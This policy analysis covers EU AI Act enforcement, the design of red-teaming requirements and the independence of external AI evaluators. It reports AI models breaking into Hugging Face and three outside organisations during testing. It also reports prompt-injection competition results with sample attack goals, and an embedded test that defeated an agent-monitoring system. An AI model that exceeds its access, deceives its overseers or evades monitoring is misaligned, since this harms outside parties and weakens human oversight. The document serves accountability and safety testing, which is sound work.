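The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its main powers. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require access to it, and fine the company. It can also order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before giving such an order, it normally holds talks in which the company can offer its own commitments.

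The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

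The AI Office has few people to assess the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 staff, while the Code's chairs had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) warned in November that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself. Some outside testing had begun by September 10, when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

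The first serious enforcement cases are likely to concern accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

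On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research activities. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures. Signatories of the Code promise to assess systemic risks throughout development, including before release. However, the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act or failing to comply with the Commission's demands.

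The Code's elicitation rules encourage hazardous tests, in which capable models have powerful tools and few safeguards. The Code also requires sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain a model. But if the research exemption covers testing before release, the Commission may be unable to penalise a company whose sandbox fails.

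## What a red-teaming requirement must specify

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to test their safeguards against attack, but it sets no minimum number of testers, hours or attempts. Readers learn even less from a law or company report that says only "red-teaming" without describing the testing, as a large public competition in 2025 showed.

### A competition that broke all 22 models

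*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. The security company Gray Swan ran it from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute was one of the competition's sponsors. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and did not know which model they were attacking.

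The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. Each scenario gave the agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave the attackers a goal that would break those rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and attackers had to make it reveal another patient's records. In another, it sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and attackers had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. Software judged the attempts first, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could review appeals.

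More than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded (3.4%), and no model withstood the attacks. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, which is probably higher because they divided successes by user sessions, and one session could include several attempts. By this measure, the rate was 5.7% when attackers wrote to the agent directly and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page.

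A later competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, drew 464 participants and 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios an attack now counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user, so these rates are not evidence that models had improved since the first competition. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, notes that attackers again succeeded against every model at least once, but that the models differed sharply. The contest now recurs, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026.

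A single model's results can look reassuring or alarming depending on the metric. The table combines figures from the 2026 competition with results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Measure for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded in the 2026 competition | 0.5% |
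| Share of competition scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Success rate on the benchmark with one attempt | 4.7% |
| Success rate on the benchmark with ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Success rate on the benchmark with 100 attempts | 63% |

A developer could pick any of these rows and truthfully write that testers had red-teamed the model.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that red-teaming could become "security theater", a show of safety that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three produced public examples of the findings, and none disclosed its full cost. Some testers had 30–50 minutes per task, while two other exercises ran for six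 or seven months. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

Feffer and colleagues' "security theater" criticism is narrower than the phrase suggests. They objected to presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk, but they also found that it revealed problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) extends the criticism, describing red-teaming as one of the ways companies present AI's dangers as already under control.

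Most replies accept much of this and propose fixes. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should copy the reporting habits of cybersecurity, where testers and the organisations they test hold each other responsible. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard flaw reports and a centre that passes them to every affected developer. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes large public exercises. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) defend red-teaming differently in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They point out that some red-teaming only aims to prove that a failure is possible, which one good example can do without statistics. This argument supports using red-teaming to find flaws, but it doesn't support a developer who cites red-teaming as evidence of safety.

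Some practices have improved since 2024. The recurring competitions publish attempts and success rates for each model, and the organisers share data with the UK and US institutes. Developers' own reports remain uneven. VentureBeat compared companies' 2026 safety documents and found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for four settings, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one setting, and Google had published none. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some reports still mention red-teaming without describing the testers' instructions.

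### What to attack, and as whom

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades laws on how precisely they define red-teaming, from no mention at the lowest grade to comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios at the highest. Fixing the methods in law seems unwise, since attackers constantly change theirs. A law can instead set the terms of the exercise and let testers choose how to attack.

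A red-teaming requirement should first specify the exact version of the model and the safeguards around it. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off the extra filters that some of them add to their models, so the results describe the models, not the products people use. The model's name is not enough, since AISI got different results from two versions of Mythos Preview.

The requirement also has to name the harms and include the testers' instructions, which can affect the result almost as much as the choice of model. In 22,500 simulated attacks, Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model and its method fixed and changed only the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of the harm and 14.4% when they did not. The instructions came from only five templates, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The type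 of harm, which the experiment varied directly, changed the odds of success by a typical factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of target model.

More specific attack instructions can also make a model look safer. Attacks on GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded models, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they named one poison. A developer could therefore report a lower rate by giving its testers a harder goal. A regulator that cares about the poison should still name it, but should not compare the result with a rate for physical harm in general.

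The requirement must also specify the adversary, which could be a curious teenager, a criminal group or a state. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend matching the team's size, expertise, time and access to those of the attacker it imitates. They warn that vague guidance lets organisations under-resource an exercise and still claim to comply. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and would benefit from stricter rules. They write mainly about attacks on AI companies' own systems, but the same terms apply to attacks on a model. They also concede that no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states, so no commercial tester could fully meet a requirement that names such a state as the adversary.

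The same part of the rule should specify testers' tools and permissions, including whether they can use automated attackers, retrain the model, or continue a conversation after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models for Cisco with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests.

### Success, severity and when to stop

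Testers need a written definition of success before they begin. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own attack and 31% for a rival. They gave their own attack 392 responses in which to succeed and the rival only one. If each try has probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

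1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A success rate means little unless the report states how many tries each goal received.

The judge that decides whether each attack succeeded can also distort the results. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of answers from each. Yet the judge reports a success rate of 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it wrongly flags harmless answers more often for the first and misses harmful ones more often for the second. A requirement should make the developer publish how often the judge makes each kind of error on each model, measured against human judgements.

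Successful attacks also differ in severity. In the 2025 competition, leaking one patient's records and selling 1,250 overpriced vials of insulin each counted as one success. A severity grade could combine how much damage the output would allow, how reliably the attack works, and how easily other people could reuse it. The grade can then determine how soon a flaw must be fixed. Gekker and colleagues suggest two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by a retest. Those deadlines suit a system already in use, but before release a regulator can make the developer wait.

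A red-teaming requirement should specify a fixed amount of effort, which is easier to enforce than a rule that testers may stop when they no longer find anything new. In the 2026 competition, the number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so testers who waited until they found nothing new might never have stopped. Testers should complete the fixed amount even after an early success, or the report will describe only the easiest flaw.

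A fix can fail or create a new weakness, and a later update can undo it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rerunning every successful attack on each new version before release, as OpenAI did with old jailbreaks on Astra. Reruns miss variations on the old attacks, so people also need time to look for ways around the fix. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) likewise recommends that developers repeat red-teaming, especially after a structural change.

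In 2024, Feffer and colleagues proposed that the final report should state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the developer ran. Their 2026 work adds the exercise's instructions to this list. If the exact wording of the instructions would help attackers, the developer can instead describe their main features, such as their length, the harms they name and whether they include examples.

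### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make n attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

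The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If 3,000 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1,000 in a million, and a popular chatbot could quickly receive a million hostile messages. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need three million attempts without a success, which is more attempts than the 2025 competition produced.

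Small samples provide much weaker evidence. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a benchmark in which automated attackers and defenders faced each other 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. In three scenarios the attackers never succeeded, but their true success rate in each could still be about 6%.

If one attempt succeeds, the upper limit rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so testers need about 4,700 attempts to support the same 0.1% claim. They also have to fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, as with China's question samples, a developer could start again after a failure and get extra chances to pass.

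### Why attackers break the formula

Real attempts are not independent, and Claude Opus 4.5's results on the Gray Swan benchmark suggest one reason. If each attack had a separate 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, and 100 attempts about 99% of the time. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%, presumably because some goals were easy to achieve and others resisted repeated attacks. Testers who make 100 attempts on a hard goal therefore learn little about an easier one they haven't tried.

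Attackers also learn from one another and from their own failures. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models became more frequent at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an attack they could reuse. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, and at least half worked again. The million attempts that follow a clean test might therefore include almost no successes, or hundreds of thousands if somebody shares an attack that works half the time.

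In some tests, counting testers makes more sense than counting attempts. Suppose 30 testers make 100 attempts each, and each tester mostly tries variations on one idea. The test then has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, so by the 3/n rule, up to 10% of attackers of similar skill might break the model. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results, so a developer may learn more by adding better testers than by adding attempts.

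Even a perfect calculation applies only to attackers like the testers. After 6,000 attempts failed in one case, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, said the failures gave "no guarantees" against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. The 3/n bound is best read as the minimum uncertainty after a test in which no attack succeeds, and the true uncertainty is usually larger.

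### Requiring effort or requiring a result

An effort-based rule sets how much testing the developer must do, such as 1,000 expert hours. The developer can budget for the testing, and an inspector can check that it was done. Testers have no reason to hide what they find, because the developer complies whatever the outcome. But that is also the rule's main weakness, because a developer could do all the required testing, find a serious flaw and release the model anyway.

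Hours are also becoming a poor measure of effort. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era: From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes software that selected and ran attacks on a model for 68 harmful goals, without its operators writing any code. An hour of running such software is a very different amount of testing from an hour of typing prompts by hand. Counting attempts is not much better, because software can produce thousands of poor ones.

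A result-based rule requires the model to withstand the attacks. This is closer to what the public wants, but unless the rule sets a minimum effort for the testing, the cheapest way to pass is to hire weak attackers. The rule also needs numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company policy that requires red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" get dangerous help. The policy gives no figure for either term, so the company can decide what the terms mean after the test.

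Cost may be a better unit than hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably make each of four models assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. Cost combines skill, time and computing in one figure that a regulator can compare with a criminal's budget. But automated attacks are likely to get cheaper, so a regulator would have to update the amount regularly.

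A strict ban on any success would also have kept all 22 models in the 2025 competition off the market. The most workable rule probably combines a minimum effort with a required result, and blocks release only for the most severe failures. A short clause might read:

1. Before testing, the developer must file a plan with the regulator. The plan must identify the model version, safeguards, harms, adversary, tools and instructions, and define success and each grade of severity.
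2. For each harm, at least 30 testers with the adversary's skills and tools must each spend at least 40 hours and make at least 100 attempts. They must complete this work even if an early attempt succeeds.
3. The developer may not release the model while any critical flaw remains unfixed. It must fix serious flaws within four weeks of finding them.
4. After each fix, the developer must rerun the original attack 30 times without a success. Ten testers who know about the fix must then spend 40 hours each trying to get around it.
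5. The developer must repeat the exercise after any change to the model, its tools or its safeguards that could make attacks easier.
6. The developer must keep complete records for five years and publish its testers' hours, attempts and successes for each harm, along with the severity of the flaws and what it did about them.

The numbers are illustrative. If all 30 testers fail, that suggests that no more than about one in ten similar attackers would succeed. Once the developer has patched the model against an attack, 30 failed reruns support the same limit on that attack's success rate. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the 1,200 hours of initial testing would cost $240,000 per harm, or $960,000 for the four risks that the EU Code specifies. A frontier developer could afford that, although finding 30 qualified testers for biological weapons might be hard.

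The clause saves money but leaves some uncertainty, because once a developer changes the model, the earlier clean attempts are evidence about a version it no longer plans to release. Repeating all 1,200 hours after every small fix would be safer, but it would discourage developers from making such fixes. The clause also doesn't specify who employs the testers, which needs a separate rule.

### Records an inspector can check

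A developer could make 300 attempts and report 3,000, or make 30,000 and report only the tenth with the least worrying results. The first protection is a plan that the developer cannot change after seeing the results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider, what tools they have, what social engineering is allowed, and what counts as success. If the plan is too sensitive to file in full, the developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan.

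Logs show whether the developer followed the plan. Each entry should record the time, the tester, the model version, the whole exchange rather than a summary, and the verdict. For agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends also keeping the intermediate steps, such as tool calls and memory changes, because an agent can do something harmful before giving a harmless final answer. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because the existing logs lacked the information they needed.

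An inspector can compare the logs with records that the red team does not control, such as the developer's server traffic and its payments to testers. If the logs show 3,000 attempts but the servers received 300 requests, most of the logged attempts were fabricated. Thousands of nearly identical prompts sent in one night would suggest that a script sent them instead of the 30 experts.

To check the verdicts, the inspector can randomly select 100 attempts that the red team recorded as failures and mark them again. If 3% of the recorded failures had actually succeeded, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

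An inspector can check whether the logs describe the right model by rerunning the successful attacks recorded in them. Models vary in their answers, so a single failed rerun proves nothing. But if successful attacks normally work again about half the time, 20 independent reruns would all fail only about once in a million cases. If all 20 did fail, the inspector should suspect that the developer had supplied a different version. The developer therefore has to keep the tested version working, with its original safeguards and settings, for as long as it keeps the logs.

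## Who may test, and with what access

A red-teaming rule can specify the number of testers, hours and attempts and still let a developer use its own employees, who may hesitate to report a flaw that would delay a release. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this by setting out what every evaluation team needs (Appendix 3.4) and requiring companies to bring in outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5).

### What the Code gives evaluators

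Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A team testing for biological risks, for example, needs both people who understand biology and people who can get the most out of a language model. The Code's examples of suitable backgrounds include a PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method, and three years of work in a relevant field.

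The company must also give the team:

- access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal workings and written reasoning
- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help to rerun tests and find bugs

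Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators for each systemic risk. They must know the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their express permission. Otherwise it could train its model on the questions or prepare a defence before the evaluators finish. The rule is hard to enforce because the tests usually run on the developer's computers, as with MLCommons's hidden prompts.

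Companies have two ways to avoid outside evaluation. One is the exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer. The other applies if a company searched early, for example with a call for applications open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify by how much. The company also sets the terms of its offer, so low pay or a harsh confidentiality agreement could deter suitable evaluators.

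Outside testers have often had much less access than the Code promises. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In so short a time, evaluators mostly run existing tests and can rarely design new ones for the model or repeat a run ruined by a bug.

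### A score for evaluators

The Code does not specify how much expertise is adequate or how large a financial tie is too large. The AI Office is developing a scoring system that would help settle both questions. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on July 15, 2026, and published a report of the meeting on October 21.

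The system scores evaluators on qualifications and independence. For qualifications, the Office looks for knowledge of the risk and skill in evaluating models. For independence, it considers whether the developer has any managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator.

The experts' feedback was positive overall, but they raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying how the scoring works and how the Office would judge financial and management independence. The Office responded at the meeting and in its report, and describes its answers as current views that may change. The system is for evaluators that developers hire. The June invitation to the meeting, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), excluded the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to examine a model.

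Financial independence is probably the hardest criterion to score, because somebody has to pay the evaluators. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in them.

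Those rules help, but the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer matters too. An evaluator can afford to lose a client that provides 5% of its income, but probably not one that provides 60%. Under EU law, a financial auditor that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that company's audit committee. The AI Office could adopt a similar rule.

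If the Office averages the two scores, strong qualifications could offset weak independence, much as strengths offset weaknesses in the company ratings. A separate minimum score for independence would prevent this. But if the minimum is so high that few evaluators meet it, and those few are busy, more companies will be able to say they looked for an evaluator and found none available.

### Three levels of access

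The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | What testers can do | What they are likely to find | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Question the model and read its answers and reasoning, with filters off and without refusal training | Obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks | A tester misuses the unrestricted version |
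| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain the model on chosen data, see how probable each possible next word is, and see the filters' verdicts | Hidden abilities and weak points in the safeguards | Probabilities reveal the model's size or design, or methods for bypassing safeguards leak |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change the model's internal states, and examine the filters separately | Backdoors, deliberate underperformance and other behaviour that questions may miss | Someone reverse-engineers the model, perhaps even its weights |

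Testers also get more information at each level. At AL1 they learn, for example, which dangerous subjects the training data covered and which safeguards the company uses. AL2 adds a detailed description of the company's own evaluation methods, and AL3 adds the full internal reports.

Deeper access can save time. At AL2, for example, testers can see the model's word probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a dangerous request with one particular harmful sentence. A tester who can only read answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that sentence at least once. A tester who can see the probabilities could calculate the 1 in 10,000 chance from a single run. This works best for short, specific answers, because a long answer can be worded in many ways.

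Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for much more capable models, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think developers could provide AL2 now. However, even AL1, the lowest level, includes the Code's 20 business days, which is more time than the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 received.

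The match between these access levels and the Code is open to dispute. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for loss of control need white-box access to remain state of the art. If the AI Office agreed, AL3 could become the normal requirement for that risk. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting such access to a closed model.

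Most of the security risks have partial remedies. Testers can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, using temporary accounts and leaving a log of everything they do. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts to build an "Access–Risk Matrix", which sets out the risks of different kinds of access. A matrix like this would let a developer restrict the riskiest tools without refusing all deeper access.

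### Testers inside the company

A developer can also protect sensitive material by bringing testers into its offices. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access comparable to that of an employee doing similar work, including access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with inspections of banks, nuclear plants and drug factories.

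Unlike tests of a finished model, embedded evaluators can examine how a company uses its models internally. For example, the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version shortly before release could not have caught it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which made monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and nobody could have found it just by questioning the model.

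A second assessment was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

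Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week visit. The table compares these terms with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum is an association of testing organisations.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| The developer does not own the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
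| Several organisations take part, with different expertise | OpenAI has named four |
| Evaluators can publish, with time-limited redactions only to protect a few critical interests | OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | The announcement mentions none |
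| Access equals that of senior employees who do similar work | OpenAI provides selected models, evaluations and records, and decides on further requests |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like". It can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is perhaps the most serious restriction, because internal models caused the incident that led to these promises.

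Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also criticises the programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

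Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. They want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. That gives an assessment a clear end point, but evaluators could miss problems that the developer's claims don't cover.

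The AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, asks what extra qualifications evaluators need and whether a regulator should grade them publicly. It also asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, monitoring systems and incident records, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report. The answers could have legal weight, because they may influence what the Office counts as state of the art under the Code.

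Evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may also begin to see its choices as the staff do, or hope to work there. The AI Office's call mentions two possible safeguards, rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods have a precedent in banking, where some senior US examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

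### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what testers can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. It recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally.

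AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. As the levels rise, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word.

Suppose a company claims to monitor all its internal agents. At the lowest level, an auditor might spend a few weeks testing the monitors on records the company selected. If the company left out a group of agents, the auditor might never know. At the highest level, the auditor would keep checking as the systems changed and look for evidence the company could not easily fake, perhaps by comparing the list of monitored agents with independent records of computer use.

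Transluce's pilot would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, because it lasts six weeks and OpenAI decides what Transluce sees. An audit that ranks low can still find real flaws, as METR did in three weeks, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that none exist.

### What companies do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for evidence that companies act on outside tests. It covered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a potential safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

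The Belfer Center classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response by the company. It documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure could greatly overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a jailbreak would count as having done nothing, and some companies have good reasons to keep the details of a fix private. Outsiders cannot tell what the true share is.

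The Belfer study recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in the food, drug and finance industries. Charnock, Williams and colleagues similarly want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. Stephen Casper worked on the Belfer study and on both papers led by Charnock, so the agreement between them is not independent. Requiring developers to reply publicly to each serious finding by a deadline would add little work and would remove most of the doubt about the 86%.

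### Who pays, chooses and edits

Developers still do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. That leaves about two external evaluations per card. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly, and some receive funding from the developers they help to evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, says in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies usually "grade themselves".

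The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant to make external evaluations more credible. It sets minimum conditions for independence and includes a checklist for disclosing conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist has serious gaps. It covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

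His examples are real evaluations. One member of METR's team for its November assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company, yet the correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". METR appears to have disclosed the discussions itself, which was more than the question required. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, which ought to cover job talks, but a specific question would be harder to overlook and easy to add.

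An evaluator's ties to a developer's competitor can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Charitable funding may not resolve concerns about evaluators' independence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding for evaluations came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

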